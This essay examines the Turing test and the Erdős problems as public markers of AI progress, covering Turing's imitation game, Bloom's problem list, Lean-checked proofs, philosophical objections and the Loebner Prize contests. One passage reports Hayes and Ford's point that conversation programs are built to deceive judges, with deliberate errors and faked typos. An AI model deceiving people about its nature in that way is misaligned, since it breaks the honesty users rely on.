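# The Turing test and the Erdős problems as public markers of AI progress, and what such markers can show

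## What the two markers are and how they came to be used

The Turing test and the Erdős problems are two public markers of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing set out the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The Erdős problems are mathematical questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website, erdosproblems.com, that lists more than 1,200 of them. Since 2025, companies, academics and hobbyists have been trying to solve them with AI.

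The Turing test and the Erdős problems have almost nothing in common as tasks, since most adults can hold a conversation but could not begin on a research problem in number theory. Both serve as markers, which are publicly known achievements that people treat as signs of general progress in AI. The recent claims mostly concern large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. These programs learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to answer questions and do tasks. When such a model passes for human or settles an old conjecture, some commentators take it as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly the ability to do most intellectual tasks at human level, while others reply that the feat proves nothing. Definitions of AGI differ, so a claim about it means little until the speaker says which definition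 they are using.

Both conclusions go far beyond a single result. Headlines seldom include the facts needed to judge whether the result supports them, such as who picked the task and how many attempts failed before one succeeded. For both markers, what we can infer from a milestone depends on how people chose it, how the system reached it and how the news became public.

### The imitation game

Turing opened his paper with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph. Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and Turing argued that if those definitions followed ordinary usage, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll. He thought this absurd and replaced the question with a game.

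In the first version of the game, all three players are human. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions them both and then must say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C get it wrong. If C asks about his hair, he might describe a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can say the same thing. The answers are sent by teleprinter or relayed by a go-between so that C can't hear the players' voices.

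A machine then takes the part of A, the man. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now decide wrongly as often as when the game is played between a man and a woman. The standard is comparative, so the machine only has to fool interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does.

The paper is inconsistent about who plays B. A few pages later a man plays B, and the interrogator's job looks more like telling a computer from a human. Jack Copeland, who edited a 2004 collection of Turing's writings, describes the game this way, as having a computer, a human interrogator and a human "foil". That is roughly what people now mean by the Turing test. In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine and must pick the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine.

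Turing preferred the game to the old question partly because typed conversation separates a person's intellectual abilities from the physical ones, so a machine is not penalized for lacking human skin. It also lets the interrogator bring in almost any subject. In Turing's specimen exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and is asked to add 34957 to 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, which is too low by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error there, but it fits his assumption that the best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. The witness is judged on resemblance to a person, so a correct sum helps only so far as a person would have got it right.

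Turing was also asking what is possible, more than what the machines of his day could do. He allowed only digital computers into the game, and explained that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, and a suitable programme, can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states. His question became whether some such computer could play A's part satisfactorily. He foresaw the suggestion to run the trial with a number of interrogators and tabulate the results, and replied that he was not asking about the computers then available. But he also made a forecast for about fifty years ahead that included a time limit and a percentage, and later readers could easily have treated those figures as a pass mark.

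An earlier, restricted form of the game appears at the end of Turing's *Intelligent Machinery*, and he returned to the subject in 1951 and 1952.

### Erdős and his prizes

Erdős (1913–1996) wrote more than 1,500 papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he lived out of a suitcase for years, stayed with friends, and posed problems in papers and in letters to mathematicians around the world. He was unusual in posing many hundreds of them, and he often promised his own money to the first person to solve one. The sums ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he considered hard or important.

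The prize money is therefore a rough guide to difficulty. On the site's page of common questions, Bloom calls it a reasonable measure of how interesting or difficult Erdős thought a problem was, though Erdős did not always name the same sum for the same problem. Solvers can still claim the money under the terms in the Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems*. The offer must appear in one of Erdős's own publications, and the solution must have been published in a reputable peer-reviewed journal, with no earlier published solution. A proof posted only on a web forum does not qualify, whether it comes from a person or a machine. The Foundation has no legal duty to pay and may award only part of a prize.

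Many of the problems take one line to state. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, number 242 on Bloom's site, is that for every whole number *n* above 2 there are three different positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* with 4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Nobody had proved the conjecture by August 2026.

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was eighteen. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the second has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. According to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, this was probably the oldest of his conjectures still open when an AI model found a counterexample in 2026. A schoolchild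 could follow the conjecture, but nobody could tell from its wording how much work an answer would take.

### Bloom's list

Others had collected at least some of Erdős's questions before Bloom did. UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* is an online continuation of a 1998 book by Fan Chung and Ron Graham and covers only graph theory, the study of networks of points and links. Chung's students launched it in 2010, and it holds 170 problems, according to the lecture slides *The problem solving legacy of Paul Erdos*.

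Bloom works on number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite things, which were also Erdős's main subjects. He found it hard to keep track of which of Erdős's problems had been solved and which had been forgotten. In early 2023 he began a list for his own use, starting with a couple of hundred problems. He put it on a website, using code written by ChatGPT, mainly so that he could reach it from anywhere.

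Bloom wanted more than convenience. Quanta Magazine reports that he wondered whether modern techniques that Erdős never knew could solve the more obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" to show where mathematical knowledge stops.

The list is Bloom's personal selection. A problem qualifies if Erdős included it in one of his published problem lists or offered money for it. Otherwise, Bloom usually wants a question that makes sense and is of some interest on its own, which excludes a passing "can this be improved?" after a technical lemma. He often changes Erdős's wording, and where the original is ambiguous he chooses the most sensible version. Some entries are other people's questions that Erdős liked and repeated. An entry such as Bloom's *Erdős Problem #143* describes progress so far, with references, and shows whether anyone has said that they are working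 on the problem or that it looks tractable.

A problem is labelled "open" when the maintainer of the site knows of no solution, but one may still exist. Bloom tells visitors not to assume that these problems are really unsolved, and to search the literature before putting in serious effort. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, two mathematicians who used a language model to look for lost solutions, wrote in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that in practice "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. The label therefore doesn't mean that mathematicians have tried to solve the problem and failed.

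Several snapshots show how the list has grown. The earliest is in escabeche's forum post *You won't remember all my Erdős problems* (2024). The latest is in Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which charts the public database that Bloom maintains with Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles.

| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Open or unresolved | Source |
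|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 430 | escabeche |
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 | *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | Quanta Magazine |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | Willems |

(The 430 and the 420 come from subtraction.)

The number of open problems has hardly changed, going from 640 in September 2025, the first snapshot that Willems uses, to 645 thirteen months later. The number of solved problems rose by 224 over that time, but Bloom and his helpers also added 229 problems to the list, 54 of them already solved. So the rise in the solved share, from 35.5% to 47.2%, partly reflects which problems they chose to add.

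Over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems moved from open to solved, between five and six a month. The pace then rose to about thirteen a month, with 177 problems moving from open to solved between September 2025 and mid-October 2026. Not all of the increase can be credited to AI, because both figures include old solutions that somebody had only just noticed, and many more people were looking in the later period. The dates in the database also record when an editor updated an entry, and Willems warns that this does not show which AI model helped, if any did.

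### How the list became a test for AI

In August 2025, at colleagues' suggestion, Bloom added a comment section to each problem. Strangers began to work together there, including Tao, who commented regularly, and some people without a mathematics degree. By the end of the year, many of them were trying language models on the problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates the first interest to early 2025 and the surge to the end of that year. The large companies became heavily involved in the first months of 2026.

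Bloom's site attracted AI companies because it put everything in one place, according to Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who spoke to Quanta Magazine. Erdős's questions had been scattered across a thousand or more papers, and nobody had gathered them all. With the site, a company could give a model hundreds of open problems in a batch, each already short and self-contained.

The subject matter also helped, because most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other parts of mathematics. Bloom told Physics World that as far as he knew AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a much more abstract field. Success on the list is therefore evidence about some kinds of mathematics, ones that suit the models.

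The problems on the list range from minor curiosities to central questions of a field, so even a mediocre system has some chance of solving one. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (2026) identifies the large number of problems as the list's advantage. The same article quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thinks most solutions will have no wider implications. A result without such implications can sit unnoticed in an old paper for decades, so a problem labelled "open" may already have been solved.

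A test also needs a way of marking the answers. An ordinary proof, written in English and symbols, has to be read by an expert, and experts are few and take a long time. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. The alternative is a formal proof, written in a language that a computer program can check step by step. For Erdős problems, that language is usually Lean. The author writes out the definitions, the statement and the argument in Lean. Whether the author is a person or an AI, the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from its basic rules or from results that have passed the same check.

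Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file. Someone still has to check that this statement matches what Erdős asked, and an error there can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Writing the statement is a separate task from writing the solution. Google DeepMind runs a public library, Formal Conjectures, that holds statements of many open problems without solutions.

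Writing a solution in Lean can take a huge amount of work even when the mathematics is finished. OpenAI's 2026 resolution of the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's best-known, took 18 pages in ordinary language. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the argument relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain, according to Epoch AI. By Willems's count, the database recorded Lean solutions for 313 of the 576 resolved problems by mid-October 2026, and confidence in solutions to the other 263 still depends on human readers.

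All this made the list an informal test rather than a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that every system receives under the same stated conditions. Bloom's list changes from month to month. Anyone may attempt any problem, with any amount of help and computing power, and doesn't have to report failures.

Bloom has criticised the use of his list as a benchmark. He and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI write that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, in importance and in how much effort anyone had put into them before. Many of the ones that AI solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until the website drew attention to them again. Bloom and Adamczewski name the unit distance conjecture among the famous exceptions. In February 2026, Carlo Pagano, a mathematician who worked on the Erdős problems with Google DeepMind, told Scientific American that the problems were "not great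 in some sense" and that he wanted to see AI tried on questions of broader interest.

A few problems on the list are famous and hard, but many others have been little studied. In August 2026, Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick out the open problems he considered both significant and difficult, and he chose about a tenth of them, which gives a rough idea of the proportions. A report that a machine has solved "an Erdős problem" could refer to one of those, or to a question that nobody had thought about since Erdős wrote it down.

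## What passing a test can show in principle

Philosophers have argued about the imitation game since Turing proposed it, nearly always with conversation in mind. But the questions they disagree about, such as where a machine's answers come from and what else it could do, also matter when a machine solves an open problem.

### Turing's argument and his forecast

Turing based his case on how people already judge one another. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that in its extreme form this view makes it impossible to know that anybody else thinks, since the only way to check would be to be that person. In practice, he noted, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

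Turing then compared the game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. A winter's day would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator brings up Christmas, the witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. These answers draw on metre, manners and ordinary usage, and they have to be consistent with each other. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could sustain such answers "an easy contrivance", though he might say that of a machine that played a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

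Turing meant success in the imitation game to count in a machine's favour, but he did not say that failure counts against it. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it would lose the game. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if some machine did manage to play well.

Later in the paper, Turing gives his own forecast. He believed that in about fifty years programmers could make computers play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also believed that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He argued that publishing such conjectures does no harm if readers can tell them from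 proved facts.

The 70% in that passage is Turing's guess about what computers would manage by roughly the year 2000, not a pass mark. The game as he first described it uses a different standard, which is how often a man fools the interrogator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also treats the percentage and the time limit as fixed in the forecast but adjustable in the test. It reports Copeland's observation that Turing elsewhere allowed at least 100 years for a machine to pass an unrestricted version, so he can't have thought that five minutes at 70% was the whole test.

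Later readers missed the distinction, and the organisers of a 2014 contest used 30% of judges fooled as their pass mark. Even critics of the test got the numbers wrong. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford wrongly say that Turing asked for a machine that succeeds 70% of the time in conversations of about ten minutes. In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Whitby blames commentators who changed the label from "imitation game" to "Turing test". He overstates his case when he claims that Turing was always careful to call it a game, because Turing wrote of "the validity of our test" in his reply to Jefferson.

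### Block's stored conversations

Some people have held that passing the test guarantees intelligence. A weaker claim, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the inductive view, is that passing is evidence of intelligence. An objection that refutes the first claim may barely weaken the second.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Suppose programmers list every one in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types its second line. After the interrogator's next remark, it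 picks a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour just by looking up replies. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block calculated that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences (a figure he called utterly arbitrary) and a test uses a hundred of them, the machine's list of conversations would have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects instead that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in the inner processes that Block thought decisive.

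Block's argument works against the claim that a pass guarantees intelligence, but it does much less to weaken the claim that a pass is evidence of it. If no machine could hold his giant list of replies, a judge who has just been fooled needn't suspect that one was at the other end. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, ruling out the giant list does not rule out every other way of faking intelligence. Block himself suggested that a much smaller store of replies, combined with some tricks, might do as well as most people, since people in long conversations misread things, get bored and ramble.

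Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA used tricks to imitate a psychiatrist. It picked out words such as "father" and returned a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Unlike a judge in a Turing test, who knows that a machine may be there and is looking for it, she was not trying to catch it out.

The most useful part of Block's paper for judging real systems is a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are playing each other. His games look brilliant but are no evidence of his own intelligence. Block's general point is that a performance misleads to the degree that it echoes somebody else's thinking. But he thought a machine that people designed with general methods for learning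 and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. Finding out where a language model falls between Jones and such a machine requires examining the model, because Block's thought experiment can't settle the question.

### Searle's Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book while people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out answers that look like those of a Chinese speaker, without understanding a word. A computer running the same rules does nothing more than this person, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Harnad, summarising his own paper on the argument, lists the belief that the Turing test is decisive among the views Searle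 was attacking.

Thirty years earlier, Turing had used nearly the same picture to explain the digital computer: a human clerk who works with paper and must follow a book of rules. Turing took this to show that a machine could do whatever the clerk did. Searle accepted that and asked whether the clerk understood any of the work.

One reply to the Chinese room argument is that the room as a whole might have some intelligence even if the person inside doesn't understand Chinese, especially if it also has sensors, a robot body and rules that change with experience. Another is that real computers may differ from the room in important ways, for instance if its rule book is a giant list like Block's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both replies but doesn't claim either is conclusive.

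Much of this dispute has no bearing on AGI when people define it by ability. A Chinese room that could translate contracts, plan a budget and find errors in proofs would have those abilities whether or not anything in it understood Chinese. Searle's argument is relevant to the inference that a machine has a mind because it passed, but not to the narrower claim that it can do the work.

### French's human associations

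The psychologist Robert French thought the test was too hard. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent. But he rejected the idea that anyone would build one soon, because the questions could depend on unconscious associations that come from living a human life.

French proposed ratings games to expose associations that no one could write down in full, and so no one could program into a machine. He expected English speakers in Western countries to reject "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, accept "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, and agree that a pen makes a better weapon than a grand piano makes a wheelbarrow. He also suggested timing people as they recognise words, since they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. He concluded that the test is a guarantee "not of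 intelligence, but of culturally-oriented intelligence".

The timing idea is weak because Turing designed his set-up to keep out such clues. The ratings are also less uniform than French supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that at least one of its writers thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear, because it sounds like "fugly", and expects that children would happily eat Flugblogs.

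Peter Turney of Canada's National Research Council replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that a program with no body could answer French's questions using statistics about words. His program counted how often words appeared together across 350 million web pages. A rejoinder, *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions*, reports that the program failed even on simple questions of this type, because it could not take account of context or of how the concepts in a question relate. This criticism of relying only on word co-occurrence doesn't automatically apply to language models, which do use context, so only experiments can show whether French's questions would reveal them as machines.

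French never came to think the test was too easy. In *Peeking behind the screen* he repeated that any machine that passed the ordinary typed version would be intelligent, and argued that no harder test was needed. If he was right, passing under searching questions would be very strong evidence of intelligence, but failing would be almost no evidence against it, since an intelligent machine without a human childhood would fail too.

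### Hayes and Ford's harmful goal

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, both AI researchers, were more concerned with how trying to pass the test affects a field than with what a pass would prove. A program built to win must hide any inhuman talent. Turing had accepted this, and expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Hayes and Ford wrote that work of this kind produces "an artificial con artist". They mention a winner of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs, that mistyped words on purpose and backspaced to correct them at human speed.

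They preferred the example of flight. For centuries, people who wanted to fly copied birds, and some put beaks on their machines. The Wright brothers instead divided the task into problems such as lift, stability and the ratio of power to weight, and solved them one at a time by any means that worked. Aeroplanes now fly faster and higher than birds but can't land on a branch, so none would pass a Turing test for flight. French (2012) similarly concluded in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* that computers should interact with people, not imitate them.

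This is a good argument about where to spend research money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely accepts it, adding that there is no reason to think Turing meant his game to define the whole field. But the argument doesn't show that a pass is uninformative, because a bad goal can still be a decent test, particularly for systems that nobody designed to pass it. The evidence is weaker when a system was designed to pass, which *The flawed Turing test*, a forum post, treats as a case of Goodhart's law (a measure gets worse once people aim at it).

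Hayes and Ford also objected to the test's design as an experiment. Psychology students learn early not to run an experiment that succeeds by detecting nothing. If the judge finds no difference between the human and the machine, there may be none, or the judge may have asked the wrong questions. A fair defence is that the test is supposed to ignore some differences, and that ordinary judges in fixed conditions will miss the irrelevant ones. But they will miss some relevant ones as well. A report of a pass is therefore hard to interpret if it leaves out who the judges were, how long they had or what they asked.

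Their claim that the test can register only complete success is weaker, because the share of judges who choose wrongly over many rounds gives a graded result. Judges can also say how confident they are.

### What open-ended questions can reach

The best argument for the Turing test is that the judge may ask about anything. A chess program only has to play chess, but a program in the imitation game has to respond to whatever subject the judge raises next.

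In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson compared Turing to a salesman who calls his vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. Thinking involves a range of abilities, he argued, and success in the imitation game is one example of what thinking beings can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that conversation already draws on memory, simple arithmetic, the rules of games, some politics and much else. The entry calls it "inconceivable" that a machine could be startlingly good at the imitation game and bad at every other task.

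"Inconceivable" is a strong word for a claim that one could check by giving the same machine other tasks. The defence also relies on questions that a judge could ask but that actual judges may not. A five-minute chat about the weather and a favourite film does not test arithmetic, planning or most other abilities, so a machine that passes has shown only that it can chat about those topics. The defence is much stronger for long sessions with judges who know how to probe, repeated often enough to rule out luck.

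### From a conversation to an open problem

Gunderson's complaint applies more strongly to an open problem than to the Turing test, because a judge can change the subject, while a mathematical problem is a single question. In other respects a proof is better evidence than a judge's verdict. Once Lean has checked every step and a mathematician has confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem, the result doesn't depend on a judge who might be fooled. French's and Searle's objections don't apply either, because a proof doesn't depend on humanlike associations and is valid whatever wrote it.

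When an AI system proves an Erdős conjecture, the proof by itself shows only that the system could produce it with whatever help and computing time it had. Any conclusion about the system's general ability requires further premises, each of which may be false.

The first premise is that the system did the work. If it reproduced a proof already in the literature, it is like Jones, who copied moves between his two chessboards. If a mathematician supplied the main idea, the system deserves only part of the credit.

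The problem must also have required more than a narrow skill. For example, the Erdős–Straus conjecture says that 4/*n* can be written as a sum of three unit fractions for every whole number *n* greater than 1. For any particular *n*, there are only finitely many combinations to check. If the conjecture is false, a program that only checks one *n* after another could eventually find a counterexample, and it would be no more intelligent than a pocket calculator. Proving the conjecture true would require a different method, because there are infinitely many values of *n*.

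Even when a proof is deep and original, the largest inference remains, from this problem to other problems and from mathematics to other intellectual work. Gerald Erion argued in 2001 that machines might outperform people "in limited tasks in specific environments" and still lack the common sense to cope with varied situations. A proof is no evidence either way about whether its author could run a meeting or diagnose a faulty boiler. People know from experience roughly what else a human who can prove theorems is able to do. They have much less experience with machines, whose abilities may not occur in the same combinations.

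A solution does prove something, because a correct proof that nobody had found before refutes the plain sense of the objection that a machine can "never do anything really new". Turing discussed this objection as a variant of a remark that Ada Lovelace made in 1842 about Charles Babbage's planned computer. A critic may answer that the machine only combined known techniques, but that criticism would also disqualify much of human mathematics. Turing argued that no one can be sure their own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles.

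### How far a pass should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much passing a test should change the probability that a system has general intelligence. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. In a group of 1,000 AI systems, 100 have general intelligence and 900 are narrow, so before any test, a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being general.

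Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are general and the other 900 are narrow. On a short, easy conversation test, 80% of the general systems and 40% of the narrow ones pass. That makes 80 general and 360 narrow systems, so a system that passed has an 18% chance of being general. If the same 80 general systems pass a tougher test but only 4% of the narrow ones do, which is 36, the chance rises to 80 out of 116, or 69%. The chance is higher only because fewer narrow systems passed.

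In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a general system passes ÷ chance that a narrow system passes)

The odds that the system is general rather than narrow began at 1 to 9. Passing the easy test multiplies those odds by 2, and passing the harder one multiplies them by 20. If narrow systems passed a test as often as general ones, the multiplier would be 1, and even an impressive pass would leave the odds unchanged.

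| Invented test | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Chance of being general after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, easy conversation | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| Long expert questioning | 80% | 4% | 69% | 2% |
| Long expert questioning, if most general systems seem unlike people | 30% | 4% | 45% | 7% |
| One hard open problem | 2% | 1% | 18% | 9.9% |

The last row assumes that nearly everyone fails to solve a hard problem, and that a narrow system specialised in mathematics is about half as likely to solve it as a general one. A solution is then no stronger evidence that a system is general than passing the easy conversation was, even though it is much rarer. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. Suppose each system tries a hundred such problems, with an independent chance of solving each, and we hear only that it solved at least one. About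 87% of the general systems and 63% of the narrow ones will have done so, and the chance that a successful system is general is only 13%.

People who disagree about a milestone often disagree, without saying so, about the third column. Someone who thinks only a general system could have passed will see a pass as close to proof of generality, while someone who can imagine a specialised program passing will give it little weight. Evidence about what specialised programs can do might settle this disagreement, but repeating the same success won't.

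The table also shows why failure can be weak evidence. In the third row, general systems often lose the imitation game for reasons unrelated to ability, so a failure lowers the chance that a system is general only from 10% to about 7%. For example, a machine that refused to lie would lose as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine. Hayes and Ford report that some Loebner judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed, informative paragraphs. Failure is stronger evidence when there is good reason to expect a general system to pass, as in the first two rows.

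Failing to solve a hard open problem is very weak evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence. Mathematicians have not settled the Erdős–Straus conjecture, and a machine that also fails to settle it has done no worse than they have, yet no one takes their failure as a sign that they lack general intelligence.

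## Public Turing contests and their announced winners

In 1991, organisers began holding the imitation game as a public contest, with judges and prizes. Most of the programs that entered matched words in the judge's message to prepared replies, a method that goes back to ELIZA and is very different from how today's language models work.

### Why ELIZA convinced people

Weizenbaum developed ELIZA in 1965 and published a description in 1966. The program could repeat a user's statement with the pronouns swapped, so that "my" became "your". When the input matched none of its patterns, it gave a vague reply. It had no model of what words meant, which is why researchers still use it as a baseline in experiments with language models.

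In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber attributes ELIZA's success partly to people's skill at finding patterns. They need this skill to understand each other, but it also leads them to find meaning in horoscopes and ink blots. When a program gives a vague reply, the reader works out how it might be relevant and then credits the program with the thought. ELIZA's role as a psychotherapist also helped, because therapists often answer a question with another question.

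Kenneth Colby's program PARRY simulated a paranoid patient. In 1972, Colby and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. Paranoid patients often ignore questions, so PARRY's irrelevant answers looked authentic. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing a model of an autistic child that needed only a typewriter with no computer attached and never responded. Shieber uses the term "PARRY's finesse" for the trick of choosing a character whose normal behaviour looks like a program's failures.

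### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment in New York, founded the best-known contest in 1990. The first round took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991, with Shieber as one of the referees. The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass an open test, so it made the test easier. Each contestant chose a single topic, and the judges had to stick to it and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and picked people with no special expertise in computer science.

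The judges talked to six programs and two humans. There should have been four humans, but some rented computers failed, and the resulting delay cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human-like, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The program with the best average rank won $1,500.

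On average, the judges ranked both humans above every program. But five of the ten judges classified the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human, and the San Jose Mercury News ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel". The judges mistook a machine for a person in 8 of 60 cases across the six programs. By Shieber's count, three judges also mistook a woman who was discussing Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much. The rules forced some of these errors. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and exactly two were, so any judge who classified a human as a machine also had to classify a machine as human.

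Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" as his topic, though it is really a style, and one that allows nonsense. After the contest, Shieber asked him how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub first suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, and then suggested asking the same question several times, but the rules banned both.

Weintraub won again in 1992 with "men vs. women", and won four of the first five contests in all. The organisers dropped the topic restriction in 1995, but playing a character remained a good strategy. *Human-Computer Conversation* mentions an Australian entry that played a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Jason Hutchens, who won in 1996, wrote a paper that year called *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*.

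Judges had more than twenty minutes with each human–machine pair from 2004 to 2007, but five in 2008, when Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran the contest at the University of Reading. Shah (2009) explained that they proposed five minutes because they felt the machines were not ready for the longer format. That year, a program called Elbot fooled three of its twelve judges, or 25%, and one more would have made it 33%. From 2010, judges had 25 minutes.

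The annual winner received a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, however poor the programs were. The Computer Museum announced in 1991 that the first program to pass an open-ended test would earn at least $100,000 and end the contest. Loebner later replaced this with two prizes: a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation, and a gold medal and $100,000 for one that could also handle sound and images. Loebner (2001) told Harnad that he had set the audio-visual requirement after his prize committee resigned en masse. Nobody won silver or gold. Forecasting questions about general AI later used the silver medal's conditions. The contest kept its Turing test format through 2018. In 2019, the last year it ran, members of the public chatted with programs that they knew were programs.

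### Springs and airfoils

Shieber thought the contest had no clear purpose and that its restrictions had destroyed the point of Turing's open-ended game. The restrictions were also hard to apply. Before the event, the referees spent time working out what someone might naturally ask a stranger on a plane about Washington. They decided that a question about zoos was acceptable and one about whether the city is bigger than a breadbasket was not, but they had difficulty deciding about marmosets.

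Shieber also objected to holding a contest so far ahead of the science. He compared this to offering an annual prize for human-powered flight in 1492. The first winner would strap big springs to his shoes, and with only a year until the next contest, everyone would build bigger springs because nobody would have time to invent the airfoil. Shieber preferred an occasional award, in which experts would reward important ideas even if they didn't help anyone win a Turing test that year.

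Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main aim had been to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades but never held. Primitive winners didn't worry him, because they would encourage others to enter, and a guaranteed yearly prize left time for long-term work. As for springs, he pointed out that Mozart had complained of a sore backside after riding to Vienna in a mail coach in 1781, so an early craze for springs might have done some good.

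Loebner was partly right about the test, since Shieber's own paper contains many practical lessons from the first contest. His other claim, that the prize would measure the state of the art, is weaker, because the time limits and topics kept changing and the bronze medal showed only who had beaten that year's other entrants. Weintraub's run of wins supported Shieber's prediction about tricks. The silver and gold medals were a better measure because their standard was high and did not depend on the other entrants.

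### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

Warwick and Shah organised another event at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. The second day was the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Thirty judges, thirty hidden humans and five programs took part. In each test, a judge had five minutes to converse with one human and one program on a split screen, and could raise any subject. Each judge did five tests, one with each program, for a total of 150.

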